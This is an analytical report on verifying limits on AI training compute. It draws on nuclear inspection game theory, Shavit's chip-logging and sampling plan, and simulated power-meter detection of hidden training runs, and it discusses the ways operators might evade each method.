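*Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) shows that an inspector who revises the plan after each visit ends up with the same inspection dates and expected detection delays as one who fixes the plan beforehand. The inspector learns little from a visit that finds nothing, since either the operator is honest or the check failed. This result is convenient for an agency that has to book inspectors across many countries.

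### A storage hall and a fuel plant

Avenhaus and Krieger apply the games to two facilities at Lingen in northern Germany. One is a hall where a nuclear power station keeps spent fuel in sealed casks. Euratom checks it every three months, so IAEA inspectors have three possible dates between inventories when they could join. The other is a factory that makes uranium fuel. Inspectors visited it every six to eight weeks, but Avenhaus and Krieger assume a visit every two months, which gives five possible dates.

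The table gives the expected delay in months if every inspection is perfect. We converted the figures from the quarters and two-month periods in the report.

| What the operator can do | When the IAEA can come | Storage, 1 visit | Storage, 2 visits | Fuel plant, 1 visit | Fuel plant, 2 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose a start in advance | Only with Euratom | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
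| Must choose a start in advance | Any day | 4.4 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Can react to each visit | Either | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

In the report, the conversion time for spent fuel is three months. The average violation would be shorter than that only with two visits on freely chosen days to an operator who can't react, and some violations would still last longer than the average. A drawback of choosing the days freely is that the plant must host IAEA and Euratom inspectors on separate days.

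An inspection of the storage hall can miss a broken seal. One cask holds enough plutonium for a bomb, so there may be only one broken seal to find. Checking a seal takes about five minutes, and radiation is a reason to keep visits short. In the report's example, an inspector has two hours in a hall with 100 casks, enough time to check 24 seals. Avenhaus and Krieger use 0.24 as the chance of missing the broken seal, but by their own formula it is the chance of finding it. With the correct value of 0.76, one visit on a Euratom date gives an expected detection delay of nearly ten months instead of about six and a half (own calculation).

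More visits can make up for checking fewer seals at each one. If the operator reacts, only the product k × q matters, so one visit that checks 78 seals is as effective as two that check 39 each. If the operator has to commit in advance and the IAEA comes on Euratom's dates, fewer, more thorough visits need slightly less checking in total. For example, an expected delay of six months requires checking 84 seals in one visit or 50 in each of two. Travel and paperwork also favor fewer visits, unless 84 seals are too many to check in a day.

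The evidence inspectors find also differs between the two plants. A broken seal is strong evidence, and inspectors can look inside the cask. At the fuel plant, they may find only a discrepancy between the declared and measured amounts, and must wait for the annual inventory to learn whether material is missing. A suspicious pattern in a data center's power record is more like this discrepancy than like a broken seal.

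Every storage site has an annual inventory, but the IAEA does not necessarily add an interim inspection. Germany had 16 such sites, and the IAEA proposed giving each a 20% chance of one random interim inspection a year, with 24 hours' notice. If the inspection is perfect and the operator must commit in advance, the expected detection delay is e^(−0.2) of a year, or 299 days (own calculation). Avenhaus and Krieger remark that the agreement between the IAEA and Euratom contained no justification for the 20%.

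### Misses and false alarms

The last calculation uses the general result that an unobserved inspection with sensitivity q limits the expected delay to e^(−q) of the year. A perfect inspection (q = 1) limits it to 134 days, and one that misses half of all violations (q = 0.5) limits it to 221 days.

False alarms lengthen the expected delay. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, the operator notices the inspection only if it raises a false alarm, and then knows that no other visit will come before the end of the year. The effect is small if false alarms are rare. With perfect sensitivity, a 5% chance of a false alarm raises the delay from 134 to 136 days under their formula. A 24% chance, the yearly figure calculated earlier for an honest data center with 27 audited windows, raises it to 142 days (own calculations). If every inspection raised an alarm, the operator would always know when it had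 taken place, and the delay would return to half a year.

False alarms also cost both sides money. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) add these costs to a game with two visits and an operator who reacts to each one. They conclude that planners may ignore false alarms when choosing dates, because the effect should be very small. This holds only if false alarms are rare or cheap. In their numerical example, the expected cost of a false alarm at each visit is a tenth of what the operator would gain from a year of violation. The best dates then move from 0.25 and 0.5 of the year to about 0.16 and 0.37, so the first visit is about a month earlier and the second about a month and a half earlier.

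According to the same paper, if there are no false alarms, the operator stays honest when the penalty for detection outweighs the gain over the expected delay. In the example, each visit misses half of all violations, so the expected delay is half a year and the penalty must exceed half a year's gain. With the false alarms included, the penalty must exceed about 0.63 of a year's gain (own calculation from the paper's formula), because an honest operator also has to clear up false alarms, which makes honesty less attractive.

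### A violation that ends before the inspector comes

In all these games, a violation that has begun is still visible at the next inspection. This is true of a broken seal, but a training run can finish before inspectors arrive and leave every chip in its rack, so they may see no sign of it.

Suppose an inspector visits a data center once a year, on one of Diamond's dates, and can see only what is running that day. None of those dates falls after mid-August, so an operator can start a 30-day run on 1 September and finish it on 30 September with no risk of detection. Starting that late is the operator's best choice at the data center, but it would be a poor choice at a nuclear plant, where the inventory would expose the violation four months later.

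An announced visit does no better than an unannounced one. In game-theoretic models of nuclear inspections, announcing the dates is harmless only because the operator can't undo the violation before the inspector arrives.

The game with a deadline fits a live visit better, because the inspector succeeds only by arriving before the run ends. Avenhaus and Krieger solve a small version with one perfect inspection and three possible dates. The inspector should choose each date with equal probability, which gives a one-in-three chance of detecting the violation in time. For one visit and a 30-day run in a 365-day year, the same reasoning gives a chance of one in twelve (own calculation). The inspector picks at random from twelve days spaced 30 days apart, and the operator picks at random from twelve runs that don't overlap. Better timing can't raise this chance, so the verifier needs more visits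 or a lasting record.

The nuclear results apply again if the record is complete and genuine. The sensitivity q is then the chance that an audit of the stored windows reveals the run, for example 0.9 if the verifier opens enough of them. The year-end audit must also be nearly certain to find the run, as the inventory is in the nuclear games. For an unbroken 30-day run and a perfect detector, opening one window from every 15-day interval is enough.

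Data-center verifiers may have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because, if they hold the meter's readings themselves, they can examine them without the operator noticing, as Diamond's model requires. One such audit with a sensitivity of 0.9, followed by one at year-end that is certain to detect a violation, limits the expected detection delay to 148 days, compared with 192 if the operator sees the first audit and reacts (own calculation).

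Both delays are much longer than a 30-day run. Detection after 148 days may still deter an operator who fears the penalty, but it comes too late to prevent the training. By the formula for a reacting operator, it takes 13 audits a year at a sensitivity of 0.9 to bring the expected delay below 30 days. For a 7-day run, even audits with perfect sensitivity would have to be weekly (own calculations).

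Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, since they can't measure fuel that a factory has already shipped. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a remedy that the IAEA and its partners tried at a plant making low-enriched fuel. The operator declares the contents of each item before knowing whether an inspection will come, then keeps the item available for an agreed time. Inspectors who arrive at random can check a sample and draw conclusions about everything the operator declared, including items that passed through when no inspector was there. The data-center equivalent is a record that the operator commits to immediately and keeps until the verifier has had a chance to sample from it.

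## Inspecting chips that keep a log: Shavit's 2023 plan

In 2023, Shavit proposed building this kind of record into AI chips, and appears to have been the first to calculate how large a sample inspectors would need to catch a training run. Inspectors would sample chips instead of time windows, so a run's chance of escaping detection depends on how many chips it used as well as how long it lasted.

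### How a chip records its own work

During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, called a shard, which changes with every update. Under Shavit's plan, the chip's firmware (built-in low-level software) takes a snapshot of the shard at random moments, on average once every ten days in the worked examples. It briefly freezes the chip, copies the shard to storage that the operator controls, and computes a hash of the copy. The firmware then stores the hash in on-chip memory that only it can change, or sends the hash to a server that the verifier trusts. The hash commits the operator to those weights without revealing them.

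A run in March therefore leaves hashes that inspectors can still read in November, and inspectors have more than one chance to find them. If each month's sample has a 90% chance of exposing a finished run, two months' samples have a 99% chance (own calculation), as long as the chips keep their hashes.

Snapshots slow training because the other chips may have to wait while one is frozen. A run on 3,800 chips would produce about 380 snapshots a day. If each one stopped the whole run for a second, the operator would lose 0.4% of its training time. The loss would be nearly 12% on 100,000 chips (own calculations). Shavit therefore recommends taking snapshots as rarely as the sampling plan allows.

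The inspector either visits the data center or has the chosen chips sent to a neutral site. The inspector then confirms that each chip's serial number is the one requested, reads the hashes, and looks for signs of tampering with the logging. For each hash, the operator must supply a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in order, and intermediate copies of the weights. The verifier tests the transcript by rerunning parts of it. The operator has to keep transcripts for small runs too, because a single shard doesn't show how large a run it came from.

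### How many chips to inspect

The formula uses these quantities:

- H is the amount of computation, in operations, that the verifier wants to be able to catch.
- a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the operator owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day.
- T_m is the length of a monitoring period in days.
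- p is the detection probability the verifier wants.
- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.

One chip performs aT operations during the run, so the operator needs at least H/(aT) chips. A chip drawn at random from the operator's stock has a probability of H/(aTC) of being one of them. It must also have taken a snapshot. Snapshots come at random moments, so a chip that works on the run for a whole monitoring period takes none with probability e^(−f × T_m). Each inspection therefore exposes the run with probability

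x = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

This has the same form as the earlier calculation for an imperfect detector, with the chance of a snapshot in place of the window sensitivity.

A run of T days passes through T/T_m monitoring periods, with s inspections in each. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − x)^(s × T/T_m). Setting this to at most 1 − p and solving for s gives Shavit's formula:

s ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − x) × T_m/T

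In Shavit's table, the run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, the target is a 90% chance of detection, and f is 0.1. The chips are Nvidia H100s, which perform 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day at full speed. In one row, an operator with 100,000 chips does a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the European threshold. The run needs 3,819 chips, or 3.82% of the operator's total. At this f, a chip takes three snapshots in 30 days on average, and about 5% of chips take none. Multiplying 3.82% by 95% gives x = 3.63%, and the formula then gives 62.3 inspections per period, or 758 a year.

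Shavit's table says 771. The difference comes from a common shortcut, replacing ln(1 − x) with −x, which reproduces the printed figures. It makes little difference when x is small, but it overstates the number of inspections when a run uses much of the stock. We recalculated the column for 100,000 chips:

| Run | Operations | H100s needed for 30 days | Inspections a year, Shavit's table | Inspections a year, exact formula |
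|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 121 | 24,300 | 24,300 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 5.76 × 10²³ | 222 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 988 | 2,980 | 2,970 |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 3,819 | 771 | 758 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 48,997 | 60 | 45 |

To catch a run of a given size, the verifier has to inspect a nearly fixed fraction of all chips each year, however many there are. That fraction is about 24% for a run the size of GPT-3's and under 1% for a run of about 10²⁵ operations.

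The table's figures range from 7 inspections a year, for a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and an operator with 1,000 chips, to 2.43 million, for a GPT-3-sized run hidden among 10 million chips. The figure of 7 is a product of the shortcut, since 1,000 chips can't complete that run in 30 days and the exact formula has no solution for this case.

Shavit assumes that training uses every chip at full speed. At the 40% utilization we assumed earlier, the same run would occupy 2.5 times as many chips, and 295 inspections a year would be enough. But if chips took a snapshot every 100 days instead of every ten, the verifier would need about 2,800 inspections instead of 758 (own calculations).

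### A worldwide inspectorate

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor every AI chip in the world. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. Monitoring at that level would take about 232,000 inspections a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000, which is four or five per working day. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

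The number of inspectors rises in proportion to the number of chips, so each further 10 million chips would require another 232 inspectors. Ten million was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023.

Operators would also have to take chips out of service for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a similar scheme for enforcing US export controls. The government would pick serial numbers at random and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centers already replace chips that fail. At one supercomputing center with 1,056 chips, about 0.45% failed each year. Shavit's plan would remove only a tenth as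 many chips if the target were a run of about 10²⁶ operations. For the run of about 10²⁵, inspectors would ask for 0.76% of the chips each year, more than the share that failed at that center (own calculation).

### Fewer chips for longer, or more chips for less time

An operator might hope to escape by running a few chips for a long time. Each inspection is then less likely to land on a chip from the run, but the run also passes through more monitoring periods, and inspectors draw a new sample in each. Shavit compares the two effects for a run that takes k times as long on 1/k as many chips. If b is the share of the stock that the original run would use, and every chip in the run has a snapshot, then

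detection probability = 1 − (1 − b/k)^(k × s)

Suppose a 30-day run would use a fifth of the operator's chips, and the verifier inspects just enough chips for a 90% chance of catching it. If the operator instead uses a tenth as many chips for ten times as long, the chance of detection falls to 87.6%. With a hundredth as many chips for a hundred times as long, it falls to 87.3%, and it never falls below 87% (own calculations from Shavit's formula). The reduction is smaller when the original run uses a smaller share of the operator's chips.

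To gain this small advantage, the operator must accept a long delay. A 30-day run stretched a hundredfold would last more than eight years. Inspectors would also have time to find the run before it finished. In the tenfold case, they have a 65% chance of finding it by the halfway point (own calculation).

Shavit proves that the opposite strategy, using many chips so briefly that most never take a snapshot, can't lower the detection probability. The run needs the same total chip time, so its chips take the same number of snapshots on average. When more chips share that time, fewer snapshots fall on a chip that already has one, so more chips end up with evidence.

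In the run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, 3,819 chips work for 30 days, and about 3,630 of them hold a snapshot at the end. If the operator instead uses 38,194 chips for three days, only about a quarter of them take a snapshot, but that is still about 9,900 chips. The same monthly sample of 63 chips would then detect the run with a probability of over 99.8% (own calculations).

Sampling windows of time has the opposite weakness, because a short run takes up little of a year's facility-wide records even though it leaves hashes on many of its chips. A verifier has to sample 287 one-hour windows for a 90% chance of detecting the 2.9-day run of 10²⁵ operations on 100,000 chips. Inspecting eight chips gives the same chance if every chip keeps a log and any snapshot counts as evidence. For the seven-hour run of 10²⁴ operations, the verifier has to inspect 80 chips or sample 2,455 windows (own calculations).

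### Why the guarantee starts at twice the threshold

Suppose the rules allow any training run of up to H operations. A snapshot is evidence of a violation only if it was taken after the run passed H, because the operator could have stopped training immediately after any earlier snapshot. A run that stops just beyond H will almost certainly leave no such snapshot.

Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. Such a run performs at least H operations after crossing the threshold, and the formula applies to this second part. With a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations, the 758 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a run twice that size. If half as many chips work for the same 30 days after crossing the threshold, the run stops at 1.5 times the threshold and the chance falls to 68% (own calculation).

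To make the 90% guarantee begin at the legal threshold, a verifier can set H to half that threshold, which raises the number of inspections from 758 to about 1,530 a year (own calculation). Catching a run before it crosses the threshold requires a still smaller H and continual chip inspections. Shavit suggests that smaller violations may matter less, since a model's measured error falls at best logarithmically as computation increases.

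### How much of the plan exists

The formula works only if the verifier knows about all of the operator's chips. Shavit proposes tracking every chip from the factory to its owner and listing it in an international register. A small share of missing entries would be enough to hide a run, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. If the register listed 99.9% of 10 million chips, the 10,000 missing ones could perform 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at 40% utilization (own calculation).

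*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a census of existing chips could easily achieve very high coverage, because a small number of companies hold most of them in a limited number of large data centers. But the owners most likely to break the rules are the least likely to cooperate. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that smugglers are certainly diverting chips to China and other unauthorized countries, though it is not known how many.

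A central register is still only a proposal, and existing tracking covers a small part of the world's chips. Nvidia has a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. It covers more than 100,000 chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*), and Nvidia will make it mandatory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips, but in mid-November Congress was still considering whether to include it in a defense bill (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). These measures would help fill in a register, but a chip's location doesn't show what it has computed.

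Inspectors must also be sure they have the right chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers already shipped to China. A stronger test than checking labels and serial numbers is to switch the chip on and have it prove its identity with a built-in cryptographic key.

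The firmware poses a harder problem. Shavit accepts that an operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector can find. If the operator disabled logging on every chip in the run, and inspectors recognized the tampering only half the time, the number of inspections needed would rise from 758 to about 1,450 a year (own calculation). If a flaw let the operator switch off logging without a trace, it could affect every chip of the same design, and then no number of inspections would be enough.

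Such flaws are common in comparable technology. Chipmakers already offer secure boot, which is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved firmware. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting computations and verifying firmware. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Many older chips lack the necessary features, and Shavit concedes that these limit how small a run the plan can detect.

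Even reliable firmware would have trouble determining when to log, because the same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish these from training. Until someone finds a way, the verifier has to exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee covers only the rest.

The last requirement is a reliable way to check transcripts. Shavit left this as an open problem because researchers had already fooled the early methods with false transcripts. Those methods were designed to stop an outsider from claiming someone else's model, but an operator hiding a violation knows how the real run went and may be willing to spend more on a false transcript than the run itself cost. The operator could, for example, present a long run as several short ones. To counter this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from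 random weights that the verifier can regenerate. Scher and Thiergart think developers could implement this within a year.

Researchers have made some progress on checking declared runs. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist divides a run into segments and commits to them as training proceeds. The verifier then re-executes a few segments, chosen with random numbers generated after the commitment. Shavit's plan would also have to start from a hash on a chip and establish the history of a run that the operator wants to hide.

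*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of many of these components in April 2026. It found that physical inspection was ready to use and that a chip register could be built with ordinary engineering. But it rated proof of training, including Shavit's combination of chip logs and transcripts, as plausible but without a working prototype. It cited an estimate that the least mature mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips.

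## A power meter that watches a whole facility for a day

A power meter requires no new firmware, chip register or transcripts. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility's power draw to find out how reliably a meter could detect a hidden training run. They simulated five-minute periods first, then whole days. The day-long simulations show how inaccurate the sampling formulas become when a detector repeatedly misses the same run.

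### Why the power rises and falls

The power draw of a training run falls each time the chips stop calculating to exchange results, because none can start the next update until the exchange is complete. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) includes power readings from a large training job. During the exchange, a chip's power can fall from near its maximum to near its idle level. The swings repeat at intervals of about one second to a few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

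A meter outside the building can pick this up because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. When 10,000 chips vary in step, their total power swings 10,000 times as much as one chip's, but if they varied independently, most of the variation would cancel and the total would typically swing only about 100 times as much (own calculation).

Grid engineers have already found such a rhythm by accident. Vanfretti (2026) describes power swings from a data-center substation on Dominion Energy's grid. The swings looked like a stability problem because they appeared after a line outage, but longer records showed that the load itself was cycling. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of the evidence behind models of data-center power, reports that the cycle repeated about 0.40 times a second.

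### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues took their model of the training runs from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of grid stability. Each run has its own rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz). Calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

Kimpson and colleagues made the training rhythm drift, since a single overheated chip or congested link in a real cluster can slow every update for minutes or hours. They also wrote their own model of inference, in which power fluctuates strongly but without a steady rhythm. In each simulated facility, one main job accounts for 90% of the AI load at its peak, and eight small jobs that train models or further train finished ones (fine-tuning) share the rest. The detector must determine whether the main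 job is training or inference.

Drift defeats simpler tests. One that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm typically strayed by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it strayed by 0.4 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which follows a tone as it moves:

1. Cut the 300-second record into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping half of the one before.
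2. Calculate each frame's spectrum, which shows how much of the variation in power occurs at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide the value in each bin by the frame's median and take the logarithm. This is the bin's contrast. It stays the same if all the fluctuations grow or shrink together.
4. Find the path through the frames, one bin per frame, that has the highest score.
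5. Report training if that score exceeds a threshold.

The score rewards bright bins and penalizes jumps:

score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of bins moved) ÷ number of frames

Each move to the next bin subtracts one unit from the path's score, so a detour is worthwhile only if it gains at least that much contrast. A real rhythm drifts slowly and stays bright, so the path can follow it. In an inference record, the bright spots are scattered, and the penalties for jumping between them cancel much of the contrast the path gains.

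There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths (own calculation), but the Viterbi algorithm is guaranteed to find the best one without trying them all. For each bin in each frame, it keeps only the best path that leads there.

The detector finds a best path in every record, even one with no rhythm, so it needs a threshold. The best path in one inference example scored 0.73. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of the simulated inference facilities exceeded.

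### How good the meter has to be

The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading may average the power over at most half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when each reading averaged over a full second, however often the meter took readings. If the power cycles once a second, every such average covers one full cycle of high and low power, so the readings barely change.

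Two readings a second is a slightly optimistic figure for the verifier. At that rate, a meter records rhythms faster than 1 Hz as slower ones, which the detector still finds. Many meters filter out fast variation to prevent this, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Existing equipment is much faster. The phasor measurement units that grid operators use report 30 or 60 times a second, according to Cheerla. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from the US national laboratory PNNL, finds them highly effective for monitoring slow oscillations.

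### What five minutes of power can show

Kimpson and colleagues tested each setting on 200 simulated five-minute records with a main training run and 200 with inference in its place. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the detector found every run at typical drifts of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A benchmark test that was given the exact average spectra of both kinds of facility found every run at every drift, so the few misses were due to the detector rather than a lack of information in the records.

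The 1% false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rates. Two of the 200 honest records exceeded the threshold, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 3.6% (own calculation).

The study simulated eight ways of disguising a run, at 46 settings in all. At 43 of them, the detector still flagged at least 95% of the windows. One method hid 55% of the windows at its extreme setting, and a variant of it hid 73%. Adding up the evidence from all paths, instead of using only the best one, raised detection of this variant from 28% to 36%, so most of the concealment doesn't depend on a weakness in how the detector picks its path.

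Both forms of the disguise make the model learn less from the same amount of computation, though neither slows the chips. Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model with and without each form. The form that hid 73% of windows needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after they retuned the training settings. The form that hid 55% needed 267% more. If the 93% penalty applied to the earlier run of 10²⁶ operations, the run would take 56 days instead of 29 on the same 100,000 chips (own calculation). However, the small model had 30 million weights, and nobody has measured the penalty for a model thousands of times larger.

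### Multiplying the evidence from window to window

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues used a sequential test to reach one decision about the whole day. The test updates a running total after each window and can stop at any time.

The test first compares the window's score with those of 5,000 simulated honest windows. The share that scored at least as high is the window's p-value. (The exact formula adds one to both counts, so that p is never zero.) The p-value is then converted into a factor:

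factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A window that only just scores in the top 1% of honest windows gives a factor of 5, one that scores above all 5,000 gives about 35, and one with a middling score gives 0.7. The test multiplies these factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two windows in a row that score above every honest window are enough, since 35.4 × 35.4 is about 1,250, and so are five in a row that only just reach the top 1% (own calculations).

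The formula makes the factor average exactly 1 at an honest facility. The product then behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one euro and bets everything on each round of a fair game. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of this gambler ever reaching 1,000 euros is at most one in 1,000, no matter how long the game lasts. The verifier can therefore keep watching and stop whenever the evidence suffices. With an ordinary test, checking the result repeatedly and stopping at the first alarm would raise the false-alarm rate.

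In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%, which is consistent with the intended 0.1%. It flagged every run with the 55% disguise within six hours. Of the runs with the 73% disguise, it flagged 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

### Why some runs stay hidden

The detector flags 27% of windows from runs with the strongest disguise. If every such run had the same 27% chance of being flagged in each window, independently of the other windows, the chance that the detector would flag none of a run's 288 windows in a day would be 0.73²⁸⁸, or less than one in 10³⁹.

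That comparison is unfair, because a single flagged window doesn't justify an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an honest facility produces about three flagged windows a day. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole day at 0.1%, the verifier has to wait for ten flags among 288 windows. The same limit requires three flags among 12 windows and five among 72. Even under these stricter rules, almost no run would stay hidden after six hours if misses were independent. We calculated the last column of the table ourselves.

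| Time watched | Windows | 55% disguise, runs flagged | 73% disguise, runs flagged | 73% disguise, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 68% | 44% | 67% |
| 6 hours | 72 | 100% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 24 hours | 288 | 100% | 87% | over 99.9% |

The 27% is an average over very different runs. How well the disguise works depends on the run's underlying rhythm, which is set by things like model size and cluster layout. When the rhythm is between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz, the detector flags only 1% to 7% of the windows. For 15 of the 200 runs, it flagged 2% or fewer, hardly more than at an honest facility. Because a run's rhythm stays the same throughout the simulated day, the detector will usually miss such a run in additional windows too.

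For 25 of the 200 runs, the product of the factors doesn't grow on average, so this test would not flag them however long the verifier watched. Counting flagged windows instead might catch a few. If the detector flags 2% of a run's windows and exactly 1% of an honest facility's, counting would detect the run with 90% probability after about ten days (own calculation). But the verifier would have to know the honest rate very precisely, because if this facility's honest work also set off the detector in 2% of windows, the verifier couldn't distinguish it from the run.

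These hidden runs also limit an audit of a whole year. Suppose a verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a 30-day run with the strongest disguise, and applies the sequential test to randomly chosen days. If the test has an independent 87% chance of detecting the run on each active day, the earlier formula gives 32 days. If instead 87% of runs are visible on every active day and the rest on none, opening 32 days gives an 81% chance and opening all 365 gives 87% (own calculations), so this meter and detector can't reach the 90% target. The operator still can't be sure of escaping unless it can predict which rhythms the detector misses.

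### What it costs to examine only part of a day

Running the detector on all 288 windows takes little computation, so a verifier with the full record has no reason to skip any. But the meter may fail for some hours, or an agreement may limit how much data the operator must hand over.

The study did not test partial audits, but we can roughly estimate from its simulated results how many runs they would catch. The rhythm and the background jobs stay the same all day, so 72 windows scattered over the day should contain about as much evidence as 72 in a row. If the run is active all day, the table above then also applies to scattered windows. Examining a quarter of the day would catch 75% of the runs with the strongest disguise instead of 87%, and examining 12 windows would catch 44%. For an undisguised run, a handful of windows would be enough.

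A run that is active for only part of the day takes more windows to detect, because most honest windows have a factor below 1 and so lower the product. The geometric mean factor for honest windows is 0.82, so each hour of honest activity divides the product by about ten (own calculation). A seven-hour run fills 29% of a day. If each active window just reaches the top 1% and the verifier picks windows at random from that day, the product takes about 21 windows on average to pass 1,000, compared with five if the run lasts all day.

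Spreading the windows over a year makes the problem worse. A 30-day run fills 8.2% of the year, but if each active window contributes a factor of 5, the run must fill about 11% of the sample for the product to grow at all (own calculation). A verifier who multiplied the factors of windows drawn from the whole year could therefore fail to raise an alarm even if the detector flagged every active window in the sample.

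It is better to draw several windows from the same day and start a new product each day. Continuous monitoring also needs restarts, because one honest day divides the product by about 10²⁴. If a test had been running since 1 January and a training run began on 1 March, the product would take about three days to recover even if every window of the run ranked above all the honest ones, and about a week if every window just reached the top 1%. The run of 10²⁵ operations calculated earlier, which lasts 2.9 days, would end before the alarm. But each restart can cause another false alarm. With a new test every day and an alarm at 1,000, an honest facility has up to a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the alarm level to about 7,100 lowers this to 5% (own calculations).

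### Honest work with the same rhythm

All these rates come from simulated power. The training side of the model has some support. Ko and Zhu took its settings from published measurements, though they note that measurements from the newest data centers are not public. In Choukse and colleagues' production readings, power falls by more than the 30% in the model. The inference side has less support because Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their model against any measured power. This mainly affects the false-alarm rate, which depends on the power pattern of honest work. Other models of data-center power have similar gaps. Cheerla found evidence for 33 combinations of a type of model and an electrical behavior, but for 25 of them, none of the evidence came from an electrical measurement.

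The detector will flag some honest work as training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train nothing, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals, a repetitive program unrelated to AI and a power controller that switches back and forth. They let the verifier combine several features of the power record instead of relying on the path score alone, but every version of the detector still classified at least 97% of these records as training. If two loads draw power in the same pattern, no method of analyzing these readings can distinguish them.

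Measurements suggest that such loads occur in practice. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of individual processors during fine-tuning and inference. When a server always handles the same number of requests at once, the requests can start, finish and be replaced together. The server's power then rises and falls with a period close to the average time it takes to answer a request. The detector responds to periods between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, so servers that give short answers could fall in its range. At a large facility, the power swings of many servers out of step with each other would partly cancel, but nobody appears to have measured this effect at a facility's meter.

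Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the frequencies that their own instruments produce and discard signals that match. A verifier could make a similar list for each facility, but would need access to the equipment, and would then miss a training run whose power draw fluctuated at a listed frequency.

If the rules allow some training, the rhythm would show that a run is under way, but not whether it is larger than the operator declared. The total energy used also leaves this uncertain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that total energy alone puts only a weak limit on hidden computation.

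### When the rhythm is smoothed, slow or absent

Power companies want these swings reduced because they can set off oscillations in the grid. Fuller (2026), in *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective*, says that Southern Company, a US utility, limits regular fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 Hz, a range that includes everything the detector looks for. The limit is 10 megawatts, according to Cheerla. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the main component of the swing from 100,000 H100s at about 25 megawatts. If the limit uses the same measure, an honest operator with that many chips would have to remove 60% of the swing, and one with a million chips 96% (own calculations).

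A weaker swing can still reveal a run. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) points out that smoothing that acts as a linear filter doesn't change the rhythm's frequency. When Kimpson and colleagues removed half of the signal around one frequency, detection fell by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more in the middle of the range reduced detection to between 45% and 63%.

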